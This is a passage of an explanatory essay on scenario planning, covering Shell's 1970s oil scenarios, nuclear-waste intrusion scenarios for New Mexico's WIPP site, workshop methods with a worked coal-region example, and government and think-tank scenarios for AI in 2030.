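# Scenarios for large-scale, long-run questions: how to build them, use them and judge them

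## What a scenario is and how it differs from a forecast

Scenario planning is a way of preparing for a future that nobody can predict well. Planners write several accounts, called scenarios, of how a country, an industry or a technology might change over years or decades, and then ask what they would do in each. The practice began with American nuclear strategists in the 1950s and became famous through the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in the 1970s. Governments, climate researchers and firms now use it. Scenarios are easy to mistake for predictions, and many people still describe Shell's early ones as a prediction of the 1973 oil crisis.

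### One question, three answers

Suppose a coal region has 400,000 inhabitants and 12,000 jobs in mines and power stations, and its council wants to know how people there will live in 2060. An energy analyst answers with a forecast that there is a 90 percent chance that fewer than 1,000 people will work in coal there in 2060. A demographer answers with a projection that about 239,000 people will remain if the population keeps shrinking by 1.5 percent a year for the next 34 years. A planner answers with a scenario in which solar power and batteries become so cheap in the 2030s that the power stations lose money, and their owner shuts them four years ahead of schedule. Retraining has not started, so the younger miners leave. House prices fall, which attracts pensioners from the cities, and by 2060 most working people in the region look after the old.

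A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or how likely it is, that people can score against the outcome. A projection is the output of a model given stated assumptions, with no claim that those assumptions will hold. A scenario is a structured account of one way a system could develop, including the causes that lead there. Someone writing a scenario for 2060 commits to less than a forecaster about what 2060 will be like, but to more about how one event would cause another.

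Each of them can therefore be wrong in a different way. Forecast errors are the simplest. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts was that the American economy would grow by 2.1 percent in 1982. It shrank by 1.8 percent, so the error was 3.9 percentage points, with no interpretation needed. Wack (1985) used this example in *Scenarios* to argue that forecasts fail when people need them most. Probabilistic forecasts are a little harder to judge, because one miss counts against a 90 percent claim without refuting it, and a fair judge would want to see many such claims by the same analyst.

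The demographer has made an error if the arithmetic is wrong or the model handles births, deaths and migration badly. A recovery in the birth rate would not make the projection wrong, because it didn't cover that case. Readers tend to remember the number without the condition. The oceanographer Roger Revelle gave an example in a discussion among American scholars published as *Toward the Year 2000* (1967). In 1935 a national planning commission put the population of the United States in 1990 at 165 million, but the country already had 190 million people by 1965. The man who organised the work had pointed out that the figure held only if the low birth rates of the 1930s continued, but everybody ignored this condition when they used the figure. Even a correct projection may be of no use to the council if nobody believes its assumptions.

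A scenario is flawed if a step in its story has no cause, or if two steps exclude each other, such as pensioners flocking to a region whose last hospital closed ten years earlier. The planner has not made a mistake just because the region is living off lithium mining in 2060 and the scenario described something else. One may fairly object that this standard is too lenient, since a careful enough story could never be wrong. Judging the whole set of scenarios partly answers that objection. If the council received four scenarios and events fell outside all four in a way that mattered to its decisions, the planners missed something, however sound each story was.

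### What makes a good scenario

The most widely accepted definition comes from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) paraphrases their definition, in which a scenario is an imagined sequence of events that draws attention to causes and to decision points, where somebody's choice can change what follows. A picture of the coal region in 2060 would not qualify, because it contains no sequence. The decision points matter as much as the causes. For example, the owner of the power stations chose to close them early, and the council could have started retraining sooner.

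Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, gathered more than 400 full and partial definitions and found a good deal of agreement, although futures researchers have complained for decades that nobody agrees on what a scenario is. The shared view is that scenarios concern the future and the outside forces at work in it, are possible and plausible, take the form of a story, and come in sets whose members are real alternatives to one another. Some of that agreement probably reflects the sample, which came mainly from writers in a single tradition, the Shell-associated workshop method called intuitive logics. Kahn and Wiener did not require a set, but the requirement is important because people are likely to read a single scenario as a forecast.

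Planners usually judge scenarios by five criteria, which Abdelwahed and colleagues collect from the literature:

- A scenario is plausible if it can happen.
- It is internally consistent if the lines of reasoning it combines agree with one another.
- It is relevant if it bears on the decision that its readers face.
- It is challenging if it goes against what the organisation expects.
- The set is differentiated if its members differ in structure, and are more than variations on one base case.

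Consistency is harder to check than it seems, because each step of a story may be possible when it happens even though the whole story contradicts itself. Abdelwahed and colleagues give the case of an oil cartel that imposes an embargo and later splits. Either event could happen, but a story in which the embargo is still in force after the cartel has split contradicts itself. Carelessly built sets of scenarios fail on differentiation. Wack's example was a pair of scenarios in which oil costs $20 or $40 a barrel in 1995. The pair doesn't help managers decide anything, because it only puts numbers on an uncertainty they already know about.

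It is hard to make scenarios both relevant and challenging. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), a history of scenario planning at Shell by two former insiders, reports that the company's top management largely ignored its scenarios in the 1980s, although they were plausible and challenging. One explanation was that the scenario team had stopped listening to the executives' concerns. Later heads of the team responded with long interviews, and one spent his first six months questioning more than 100 executives for three or four hours each.

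### Why plausible does not mean likely

In ordinary English, "plausible" tends to mean "probably true". Scenario planners use it to mean only that something could happen. According to Wilkinson and Kupers, in the early years at Shell Wack encouraged the team to consider any scenario that logical reasoning could not rule out, and he gave this up only because it produced too many. The number of scenarios that pass this test is a reason not to read "plausible" as "probable". If twenty scenarios pass and no two of them can both come true, their probabilities add up to at most 100 percent, so they average 5 percent or less.

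Adding detail to a scenario lowers its odds further. In 1972 Shell's planners examined a scenario in which the world found enough oil to go on as before. The company's exploration staff gave each oil province, taken alone, a 30 percent chance of yielding the reserves needed to meet demand in 1985. Success in any one province was plausible, but the scenario required success in all of them at once, which the planners called a miracle. If the chances were independent, three provinces would all succeed 2.7 percent of the time and five provinces about 0.2 percent.

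### A scenario as a thought experiment

That scenario required two more miracles. Wack, who led Shell's scenario work for most of the 1970s, described how the planners found them. They assumed that oil would be so plentiful that nothing had to change, then worked out what else would have to be true. Saudi Arabia would have to pump 24 million barrels a day, Africa 13 million, and Alaska and Canada 6 million. The producing countries would have to empty their fields to suit their customers, and bank money they could not spend while inflation eroded its value. Because no spare capacity would remain, there could be no war in the Middle East, no serious accident and no unexpected peak in demand. This showed managers who had been planning for business as usual what they had been assuming.

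A scenario is a thought experiment in which the planner holds some assumptions fixed and works out their consequences. Some scenarios produce a conditional claim, such as that supply will stay ample only if three unlikely things all happen. Others show only that an outcome is possible, by describing a series of steps that could lead to it from the present. Both kinds of result are inferred rather than observed. The planners who studied supply started from observations about reserves and about what governments wanted, and their conclusion is no firmer than those observations. The coal region's planner cannot cite the scenario as evidence that young miners leave when retraining comes late, because the planner put that into the story. The evidence has to come from real regions where mines have closed.

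*Grasping the Future*, an essay on the site Writings by Ray Kurzweil, argues that each scenario should follow strictly from its assumptions about driving forces (the factors outside the planner's control that most shape the outcome), even if it looks exaggerated, since the real future will probably mix elements of several scenarios. This is hard to reconcile with the demand for plausibility. The approach suits a scenario meant to expose an assumption, like the one with the three miracles, better than one that a council will use to plan its schools.

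### Predictive, exploratory and normative scenarios

Scenario writers also start from different questions. Lena Börjeson and four colleagues distinguished three in a 2006 typology, one of several that Crawford's *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology* incorporates into a larger scheme.

A predictive scenario describes what is expected to happen, either on the most likely course or after a particular event. For the coal region, a writer might assume that the larger power station closes on its announced date and work out what happens to local tax income over the next five years. An exploratory scenario starts from the present and describes what could happen, like the story of early closure and arriving pensioners. A normative scenario starts from a desired end state and describes how people could reach it. The council might decide that in 2060 the region should have as many jobs as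 today, none of them in coal, and work backwards to the colleges that would have to open by 2035.

Predictive scenarios are the type most similar to forecasts. If the writer presents a story as what they expect to happen, it is a forecast in narrative form, and readers can fairly judge its accuracy. *AI 2027*, a story about AI development that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025 as their best guess, is an example.

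The three questions roughly match three schools of practice. Wilkinson and Kupers write that American planners came to emphasise probability and French planners what should happen, while Shell's planners avoided both and asked for plausibility. In practice the schools overlapped: Wack himself described one family of Shell's scenarios as the most likely outcome.

### From Kahn to Shell

Kahn worked in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that served the US Air Force. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014) describes his scenarios as something like imaginary war games that followed alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. In Millett's account, they persuaded the Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to many different outcomes, some much better than others. The word "scenario" came from the theatre by way of Hollywood,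 where "screenplay" had replaced it. Spaniol and Rowland repeat an account in which the humorist Leo Rosten suggested the word and Kahn liked it because it emphasised making a story more than forecasting.

In 1961 Kahn co-founded the Hudson Institute, which sold this kind of thinking to companies, and Shell was an early client. From 1965 Shell used a computer-driven planning system that assumed the oil business would keep growing and looked only six years ahead, though oil projects last much longer. That year it also told Ted Newland, a company veteran in London, to think about the future. The historian Jenny Andersson recounts in *Ghost in a Shell* (2021) how Newland and Wack, then at Shell's French company, took part in a 1967 Hudson Institute exercise that looked ahead to the year 2000 and tested the idea that growth could go on for ever.

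Shell's first full set of scenarios, in 1971, would have met most textbooks' standards, since its four stories covered a wide range and each was internally consistent. But top managers found nothing in them to act on, so the planners studied the people involved, country by country. Iran's reserves would soon start to shrink relative to its output, so it would gain more from raising prices than from pumping more. Saudi Arabia would earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had little reason to pump the 20 million barrels a day that the oil companies wanted from it by 1985. By Wack's account, no country had both ample reserves and a use for the money from pumping them.

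In September 1972 the planners showed management six new scenarios in two families. In one family, oil supply was disrupted in 1975, when a price agreement between the companies and the producing countries was due for renegotiation, and the scenarios differed in how the world responded. In the other family, which included the three miracles, the world somehow found enough energy. During 1973 the planners dropped the second family and began to treat the disruption as certain, though they admitted they did not know when it would come, how far prices would rise or how governments would react. By the definitions above, this was a forecast ("there will be a disruption") with scenarios for the parts they could not forecast.

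### What Shell did and did not foresee

In October 1973 war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Arab producers imposed an embargo on countries that supported Israel, and the price of oil shot up. Shell (2013) wrote in its history of the scenarios that the crisis shocked the world economy but not Shell. Polytechnique Insights published *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis*, and Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026) still write in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* that one of the scenarios anticipated the tripling of oil prices.

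The planners correctly foresaw that the market would turn in the sellers' favour, that spare capacity would vanish, and that producers would limit output because it paid them to, all of which contradicted what most of Shell's managers believed. They were wrong about the date by about two years and did not foresee the embargo. In *Recalling the Oil Shock of 40 Years Ago*, Darmstadter (2013) complains that anniversary coverage conflates the embargo with the price rise, which differed from it in substance and effect. The distinction matters here because Shell's scenarios concerned producers' revenues and supply. They included war mainly as one of the accidents that a world without spare capacity could not absorb.

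Shell's scenarios missed most clearly on the price of oil. Jefferson (2022), who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, went back to the scenario books in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*. A paper from January 1971 had no price above $2.75 a barrel by 1975. In the January 1973 book, the highest scenario, called "Energy Crisis", reached $6.15. The second price rise by OPEC, the producers' organisation, then took oil to $12 (Robinson, 1998). The comparison is rough because figures from those years mix the official reference price with what buyers paid, but Shell's most extreme scenario reached only about half the actual price. It was still higher than most people expected. According to an article from the weeks of the war, reposted by the New Statesman (2025), people had wondered a year earlier whether oil would pass $5 before the end of the decade.

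The story also became neater in hindsight. Wack's 1985 article calls the 1973 scenarios "the Rapids" and compares Shell to a canoeist who hears white water around the bend. But Jefferson dates that term to a scenario book of October 1974, a year after the embargo. The river diagram that Turnbull (2022) reproduces from Shell's planning papers in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* comes from the same book. This does not settle when the idea arose, since Wack was at Shell in 1973 and Jefferson was not yet there, but it is a reason to trust the dated documents over the retellings.

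It is disputed how much the scenarios changed what Shell did. Wack conceded that after the 1972 presentations no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on them, and that the embargo itself convinced many of the rest. Other oil companies had also been warning governments of shortages. The historian Bretton Fosbrook doubts that the scenarios affected Shell's operations much, but Turnbull, who worked through Wack's papers, concludes that they did influence the company. One easily traced effect is that the expectation of more expensive oil encouraged Shell to move into nuclear power. In 1973 it bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a high-temperature reactor design. By 1981, Jefferson records, Shell had concluded that nobody could build the reactor at a profit, and its partner Gulf bought it out.

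## Setting the question and choosing the driving forces

Shell's first full set of scenarios failed because top managers found nothing in it to act on. Before planners write anything, they have to decide whose decision the scenarios will serve, how far ahead to look and where the system under study ends. Then they can choose the driving forces that make the scenarios differ.

### Whose decision it is

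The coal region's council asked how people there will live in 2060. The planner can't tell from that question what to study, so she asks what the council has to decide. Within two years, the council must decide when to start retraining miners, whether to keep the region's hospital at its present size, and whether to buy the land around the power stations. The scenarios should help the council see which of these choices would still look sensible in 2060, and under what conditions.

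The choices must then stay out of the stories. Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019) explain in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems* that in the basic version of intuitive logics, the planning organisation is not an actor in its own scenarios. Its managers read each story and ask how the organisation would fare. If a story has the council opening a training college in 2029 and the region thriving by 2050, the council can't use it to compare opening the college with not opening it. The earlier story of early closure breaks this rule, because the late retraining is the council's own choice. The planner should cut the retraining, keep the cheap solar power and the owner's early closure, and let the council work out what follows with and without retraining.

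Some matters are harder to place because the council can influence them but not control them. It does not set national carbon policy, but it can lobby the government, and it can talk to the owner of the power stations about dates. One workable test is whether the council could bring about the outcome by a vote. If it couldn't, the matter belongs in the scenarios.

The outer boundary is a matter of judgement too. In 1967 the operations researcher C. West Churchman held that it is morally wrong to tame only part of a "wicked" problem, meaning a badly defined one that involves people with conflicting values. Wright and colleagues endorse this principle. Taken literally, it would oblige the council to study the whole world economy. A more modest version is to include anything that could change which option is best. The national health budget belongs inside the boundary because the hospital depends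 on it, while the world steel industry matters only through the price of coal.

### What a 10,000-year horizon does

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) stores radioactive waste from the American nuclear weapons programme 655 metres down in a salt bed in New Mexico. The Department of Energy (DOE) has to show that releases from it will stay below set limits for 10,000 years. The main danger is that people who have forgotten about the store will drill into it. In 1990 sixteen experts, in four teams of four, described the societies that might do so. *Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991) reports the results. The work informed the design of warning markers for the site and the calculation of whether it was safe enough.

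The Southwest team consisted of a physicist who also wrote science fiction, a decision analyst, a geographer and a physical scientist turned social scientist. In *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude?*, Benford, Kirkwood and colleagues divided the time after the guards leave into three periods and compared each with an equally distant stretch of the past:

- The first 100 years end about 225 years after the site opens. Going back that far leads to the late English colonies in America, and some countries have survived since then, so the team thought extrapolation possible.
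- The next 900 years correspond to the time since the Middle Ages. Virtually no political institutions have lasted that long, but the Catholic Church and some buildings have. The team expected some continuity but ruled out extrapolation.
- The last 9,000 years correspond to the time since the beginnings of agriculture. The team called any prediction for this period highly speculative and wrote a wide range of scenarios instead.

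The team also listed eight socioeconomic factors, among them water, population, loss of memory and political control, and rated how likely each was to lead to an intrusion in each period. The rating for mineral extraction rose from low to medium to high. The rating for a significantly different language was low for the first 1,000 years and high after that. The team avoided numbers at this stage because numbers might give a false sense of precision, but it still put the chance of an accidental intrusion over 10,000 years at between 1 and 25 percent.

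The stories were strange, and some were useful for that reason. In one, intelligent mining machines tunnel into the store from the side, where no sign on the surface could warn them. This gave the team a reason to propose granite or magnetic markers underground. In another, the United States and Mexico have both broken up by 2583, and archaeologists from a new Free State of Chihuahua mine the site for old tools and other manufactured goods. In a third, civilisation declines and recovers, and in 5623 an oil exploration team finds the remains of a monument and decides to drill.

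The boundary limited what these stories could show, because the department had told the teams to consider only accidents, not war or sabotage at the site. Kirkwood, who wrote the third story, admitted that it was hard to imagine a decline of civilisation in which other dangers, such as abandoned weapons and reactors, did not overshadow WIPP. A study with a wider boundary might have recommended spending the money elsewhere. One of the eight factors, the size and working life of the site, was also partly the department's own choice. The team assumed about 25 years of operation. According to Exchange Monitor's *Feds environmental document cites need for TRU disposal into 2080s*, the department now sees a role for the site into the 2080s and expects to need seven underground panels beyond the two already in planning.

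For the safety calculation, however, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires the department to assume that society will stay as it is on the day of the application, while geology, groundwater and climate may change. EPA's *Compliance Application Review Document (CARD) No. 25* (2010) explains that the agency had found no acceptable way to predict the future state of society and wanted to avoid "unverifiable and unbounded speculation". The department removed sixteen factors, including archaeological digs, changes in land use, technological development and warming from greenhouse gases, so the calculation left out much of what the four teams had imagined. The department must assume that people will go on drilling at the average rate of the past 100 years, with today's methods (Stein, *Human Intrusion Scenarios for WIPP and YMP*, 2020).

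Even this assumption soon changed. The department's first application, in 1996, used a rate of 46.8 boreholes per square kilometre per 10,000 years. DOE's *Delaware Basin Monitoring Annual Report* (2009) gives the rate for the 2009 application as 58.5, and EPA (2025) used 153.4, more than three times the original. The figures are not strictly comparable because the method of calculation has changed, but drilling in the area has changed too. The 1996 application described horizontal wells as uncommon there, while DOE's *Waste Isolation Pilot Plant Delaware Basin Monitoring Annual Report* (2024) records that all 29 wells completed near the site in the year to August 2023 had horizontal sections. Using the higher rate and several other changed assumptions, EPA found that the site still passes. The release with a one-in-ten chance of being exceeded is about a quarter of the limit for that probability.

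The regulations for Yucca Mountain, a proposed nuclear waste store in Nevada, require the department to assume that one borehole goes straight through a waste package and to work out the radiation dose. The stated reason is that nobody can estimate the probability of human intrusion so far ahead. A planner with a shorter horizon can likewise assume a shock whose odds nobody knows, such as the sudden loss of a region's largest employer, and work out its effects.

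The coal region's scenarios cover 34 years, well within the period for which the Southwest team thought extrapolation possible. That is little reassurance, since the drilling rate more than tripled in about 30 years. A horizon of 2060 still suits the council's decisions, because by then a child born now will be 34 and there will have been time to put land bought around the power stations to a new use. A horizon of 2035 would cover some of the closures but little of what follows them.

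### The eight stages

Once they have the question and the horizon, workshops in the Shell tradition follow some version of intuitive logics. There is no official version, and published ones run from five steps to fifteen or more. Wright, Bradfield and Cairns, in *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the “Intuitive Logics” method*, set out eight stages:

1. The group defines the issue, the process and the timescale.
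2. Members write down driving forces, first alone and then together. One of the authors' sample notes reads "Extent of cooperation of local government officials", which leaves open how things will turn out.
3. The group sorts the notes into clusters, tests them in discussion and names each one. In the authors' example, interest rates, zoning, funding and developers' interest are among the notes that form a cluster called "level of growth in inner city housing".
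4. For each cluster, the group describes two outcomes that are extreme but still plausible within the timescale.
5. It places the clusters on a chart, with impact on one axis and predictability on the other, and picks the two that combine the greatest impact with the least predictability. These are the critical uncertainties.
6. It crosses the two extremes of the first with the two extremes of the second, which gives a grid with four corners.
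7. It lists the broad features of the world in each corner.
8. Sub-groups write the four stories, with the main events, their order and the reasons they happen.

Many groups use a checklist at the second stage to make sure they consider politics, economics, society, technology, the environment and law. The checklist helps them cover a range of subjects, but not a range of causes. Derbyshire and Wright (2016) argue in *Augmenting the intuitive logics scenario planning method for a more comprehensive analysis* that workshops concentrate too much on what Aristotle called efficient causes, in which one event sets off another. They want groups to look for his other kinds too, such as the laws and structures that permit or block an action, and the motives of those with the power to act. In the coal region, a group that listed only events would miss any law that required the owner of a closed mine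 to restore the land, and the reason this might give the owner to keep the mine open at a loss to put off the bill.

### The coal region's four futures

Suppose the council's workshop ends its third stage with eight clusters. At the fifth stage, the members give each cluster two scores from 1 to 5, one for its effect on jobs and population by 2060 and one for how uncertain they are about it.

| Driving force | Effect | Uncertainty |
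|---|---|---|
| National carbon policy | 5 | 5 |
| Cost of storing electricity | 5 | 4 |
| Ageing of the population | 5 | 1 |
| Migration from the cities | 4 | 3 |
| National funding for hospitals | 4 | 3 |
| Demand for the region's lithium | 3 | 5 |
| World price of coal | 3 | 4 |
| Rail link to the nearest city | 3 | 2 |

Ageing matters as much as carbon policy, but it is a poor axis because the group knows roughly what will happen. Everyone who will be over 34 in 2060 is already alive. Planners call such a force predetermined and put it into all four stories. Carbon policy and storage cost are both important and uncertain, so they become the axes.

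The group now has to define the ends of each axis exactly, or the sub-groups will write about different things. It calls policy strict if the government forces coal power stations to close by 2034, and loose if the government never does. Storage is cheap if, by 2035, solar power stored overnight costs less than power from an existing coal station, and expensive if it still costs twice as much.

| | Cheap storage | Dear storage |
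|---|---|---|
| Strict policy | The power stations close by 2034, and solar farms with batteries take over their grid connections but employ only 300 people. Cheap power attracts factories in the 2040s, after many miners have left. | The power stations close by 2034, but the country can't store enough solar power and builds a nuclear plant on one of the old sites. The plant employs 2,000 people, while high electricity bills drive away other industry. |
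| Loose policy | Nobody orders the power stations to close, but they lose money from the mid-2030s and their owner shuts them in 2038, four years ahead of schedule. The government has set nothing aside for a closure it did not order, so young families leave and pensioners buy their houses. | Coal stays profitable into the 2050s, although machines reduce the number of jobs to about 5,000. The power stations wear out just before 2060, when most of the remaining miners are over 50. |

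These sketches leave out retraining, the size of the hospital and who owns the land, so the council can test each of its choices in all four. In three of the four, coal power is gone before 2040, but the amount of warning and the money that comes with closure differ greatly, which a forecast of coal jobs in 2060 would not have shown.

### Where the grid goes wrong

Carbon policy and storage cost affect each other. Cheap storage makes a strict policy less painful for voters, and a strict policy creates demand for batteries, which brings down their cost. Suppose the group gives each end of each axis even odds. If the axes were independent, every corner would have a 25 percent chance. If cheap storage raised the chance of strict policy to 80 percent, and expensive storage lowered it to 20 percent, two corners would have 40 percent each and the other two 10 percent each. In a workshop, this dependence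 shows up as a corner that nobody can explain without inventing a special reason for it. The WIPP teams had the same problem with longer lists of factors. Hora and colleagues write that the factors "are related and cannot be treated independently", since technology affects resource use both directly and through population size.

One way to fix this is to ask, before settling on the axes, whether knowing the outcome of one would change the group's view of the other. If it would change a lot, the group should replace one of the axes or use the methods for handling more than two factors. The grid still works if the link is moderate, because all four corners need to be possible but not equally likely. Loose policy with cheap storage may be one of the less likely futures for the coal region, but the council has most reason to prepare for it because closure would come with little warning and no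 money.

If each axis has an end that everyone prefers, one corner of the grid has all the good outcomes and the opposite corner has all the bad ones. A careless draft of the region's grid would have had a green boom at the top left and a dying coal town at the bottom right. Readers then treat the good corner as a target and the bad one as a warning, and skip the other two. It helps to ask who gains and who loses in each story, as practitioners do in the critical scenario method. In the strict and cheap future, factory workers gain in the 2040s but the miners of the 2030s do not. If the group cannot name a loser in the best corner or a winner in the worst, the stories need more work, or the axis measures success and should be dropped.

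A grid of four stories has no middle one, which is one of its advantages over a set of three. But councils can easily add one by asking for a fifth story based on current trends, or by averaging the four. The finance department then budgets for the middle story, and the original four go into an appendix. The average may not describe a future that any of the causes would produce. The power stations close in 2034 in one story because of a law and in 2058 in another because they wear out, but neither is a reason for them to close in 2046. The simplest fix is to refuse to add a middle story, and to have each department say what it would do in each of the four before anyone discusses which is most likely.

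Lithium demand scored as high on uncertainty as carbon policy but was dropped because it fits neither axis. Hospital funding was dropped for the same reason, even though the council has to decide about the hospital. The WIPP work shows that a group can also keep the wrong factors. Benford and colleagues started with eight and based their probability estimate on two, political control of the region and the pattern of technological development. The team put the chance that political control would change at 99.9 percent, so it was hardly an uncertainty. It also made little difference to the risk, since one member put the chance of intrusion at about 4 percent if control changed and 3 percent if the United States kept the region forever. Nearly all the risk came from the case in which technology declines and recovers. By the logic of the fifth stage, a change of control belonged in every story,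 like ageing in the coal region, and treating it that way would have left room for another factor.

Groups can bring dropped factors back at the seventh stage by giving them different outcomes in different corners, for instance a working lithium mine in one future and a failed one in another. The backwards logic method is a more thorough fix. Wright and colleagues recommend it because ordinary workshops tend to produce plausible but unsurprising stories. The group starts from the organisation's objectives, imagines an extremely good and an extremely bad result for each, and traces the causes of both. It then asks whether each result could be more extreme, and if the members think not, they must write down why. In the coal region, a group might start from a population of 100,000 in 2060 and ask what could have caused it. The closure of the hospital would probably come up early. The Boston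 team at WIPP worked in much the same way. It started from the ways people might break into the store, and listed dams, explosions and waste-injection wells as well as drilling.

A shared outlook is harder to notice from inside a group, because its members agree easily. The Southwest team found that the existing proposals for markers at WIPP were implicitly based on a picture of future intruders as twentieth-century archaeologists who knew little English. Most workshops take place inside a single organisation, and the basic method does nothing to offset differences in rank, so junior staff may keep unpopular ideas to themselves. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, a review of 59 computing papers, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) also warn that exercises run by experts are prone to bias, and they argue for involving a wider range of people. They take the point about bias from earlier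 work and did not measure it themselves.

The usual remedy is to invite outsiders with unusual but well-founded views, whom practitioners call "remarkable people". Harry Otway, who wrote the Free State story, consulted scholars of the borderlands. They found a merger of northern Mexico and the American Southwest highly credible, and objected only that it would not take several hundred years. Members can also submit their views anonymously over several rounds, or one sub-group can attack another's story. Another option is to compare the group's scores with those of outside experts. If the outsiders rate a factor as much more important and more uncertain than the insiders do, the organisation has probably found a blind spot.

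There is little evidence that these repairs work. In their 2019 review, Wright and colleagues describe a 1989 experiment in which people rated group decisions reached through structured conflict higher than those reached by seeking consensus. Participants also thought the conflict made them question assumptions more effectively. These ratings were the participants' own, so they don't show that the decisions were better. Wright and colleagues also warn that badly handled conflict can make it harder for a group to work together afterwards.

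### The charge that it is an art without rigour

These repairs are partly a response to an old complaint by business scholars, including Michael Porter and Henry Mintzberg, that scenario planning is more of an art than a science of management. Scenarios can prepare an organisation without any of them coming true, so Mintzberg misread their aim when he thought that planners were speculating about many futures in the hope of hitting on the right one. But the complaint about method is fair, because a different group following the eight stages might find different clusters, score them differently or choose different axes.

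In the most ambitious reply, Wright and colleagues draw on James Derbyshire's argument that the method can rest on the economist George Shackle's theory of potential surprise. Probabilities have to add up to 100 percent, so a planner who thinks of a fifth future and gives it some chance must take that chance from the other four. Shackle instead had people judge how hard an outcome is to believe, so a planner can find a fifth future as easy to believe as the first four without changing the earlier judgements. This suits a method that works with plausibility, provided the planner accepts Shackle's axioms, but it does not help the planner choose between driving forces such as carbon policy and lithium.

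Hora and colleagues make a more modest argument about expert judgement in general. Complex analyses always depend on it, so analysts can only choose whether to collect it openly and in a disciplined way or let it in unnoticed. This argument supports the eight stages better than the axioms do. A council that votes on its budget without scenarios is still guessing about carbon policy, but without a table of scores that others can dispute.

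It is less clear how much discipline the stages bring. Practitioners' own accounts can't settle this, because the popular ones mostly describe successes, as the 2019 review acknowledges. The four WIPP teams did not follow the eight stages, but they are a rare case of several groups working on one question. They had the same assignment, heard the same briefings and visited the same site, but produced four different structures. The Boston team worked backwards from intrusions, the Southwest team worked forwards from its eight factors, one Washington team built four futures around the use of resources, and the other combined every level of a few factors. This variety helped the people designing the markers, which had to work in as many futures as possible. A council that holds only one workshop can't see how different another group's grid would have been. It could find out with little extra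 work by having two groups work separately as far as the fifth stage and comparing the axes they choose.

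## Combining many factors and checking that they fit together

The coal region's workshop scored eight driving forces but built its grid from only two, so it left out lithium and hospital funding. If the group kept ageing fixed and gave each of the other seven forces two possible outcomes, there would be 128 combinations. That is more than anyone on the council would read, and many would make no sense. Planners have two main ways to shorten such a list. Morphological analysis removes combinations whose parts exclude one another, and cross-impact balance looks for combinations whose parts support one another.

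### Morphological analysis

Planners start by listing the possible states of each factor and forming every combination. They then check the states two at a time and remove every combination containing a pair that could not hold in the same world. When each factor has two states, one incompatible pair removes a quarter of all combinations.

When there are many factors, checking pairs of states takes far less work than checking whole combinations. Nine two-state factors give 512 combinations but only 144 pairs of states, and twenty give more than a million combinations but only 760 pairs. However, checking pairs can miss contradictions, because three states may be impossible together even if any two are compatible. For example, the coal region's population could grow despite low birth rates if people moved in, or despite low migration if birth rates were high, but it could not grow if both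 were low.

### Five AI futures for the British government

In 2023 the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) used this method to write scenarios for AI in 2030. GO-Science's 2026 update, *AI Scenarios 2030*, describes the process. The planners chose five critical uncertainties and gave each two extreme but plausible outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They tested every outcome against every other and removed the implausible or incoherent combinations, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative.

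The original report, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), scores the five winners from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

| Scenario | Global cooperation | Capability | Use | Access | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| AI "Wild West" | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

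All five have at least one score between the extremes, so the writers did not stick to the 32 combinations they started from. More importantly, no scenario scores above 3 on global cooperation, although half of the 32 combinations had it at the high end. This was partly deliberate, because GO-Science wanted policymakers to test ideas against difficult futures and left out any that were largely benign. But a cooperative world need not be benign. For example, governments could agree on rules that protect a few large companies, and a department that used only these five scenarios would not have to consider that possibility.

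The 2026 update fills some of the gap with a new scenario called "Augmented Growth", in which allied countries share safety standards and the economy booms. It also has six uncertainties, because reviewers pointed out that how widely people use AI and how it affects jobs are separate questions. Six axes with two ends each would give 64 combinations, but GO-Science reports the successive cuts only for the original set. Scores can't be compared between the two sets, because the ends of each scale depend on what was plausible at the time. A 1 for capability in the new set still means AI much more capable than in 2026.

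GO-Science acknowledges that the new scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to wider adoption, and that law, culture or limited access could prevent this. One of the 2023 scenarios, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", combined the top score for capability with a 2 for use. Departments that want to test a policy against powerful AI that few people use may now have to write that scenario themselves.

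### From 512 combinations to five scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, worked on the same subject between August 2024 and April 2025. It listed 25 parameters and kept nine. To make the nine as independent as possible, it dropped parameters that mostly act through others, such as a crisis over Taiwan, and those that mostly follow from others, such as job losses, which depend largely on how much AI can do unaided. GO-Science, however, made job losses a separate uncertainty in 2026. The Centre's choice suits a group that wants few overlaps, but a group that advises an employment ministry will probably prefer GO-Science's.

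The Centre turned each of the nine parameters into a yes-or-no question, which made 512 combinations, and published four rules for removing some of them. Because it also published how it coded each rule, outsiders can check them:

- An arms race without automated research. The Centre removed futures in which the American and Chinese governments race each other for a decisive advantage although AI cannot yet speed up AI research at least threefold. It argued that AI would not become a security priority without such gains. One can object that governments may start racing because they expect the gains.
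- Weak AI without alignment. "Scalable alignment" means a reliable method for making AI share its developer's goals even when humans can no longer judge its work. The Centre reasoned that this matters less if AI cannot speed up research, and removed the futures that lack both. Taken literally, this leaves only slow-progress futures in which somebody has solved alignment. It would have made more sense to merge the solved and unsolved cases.
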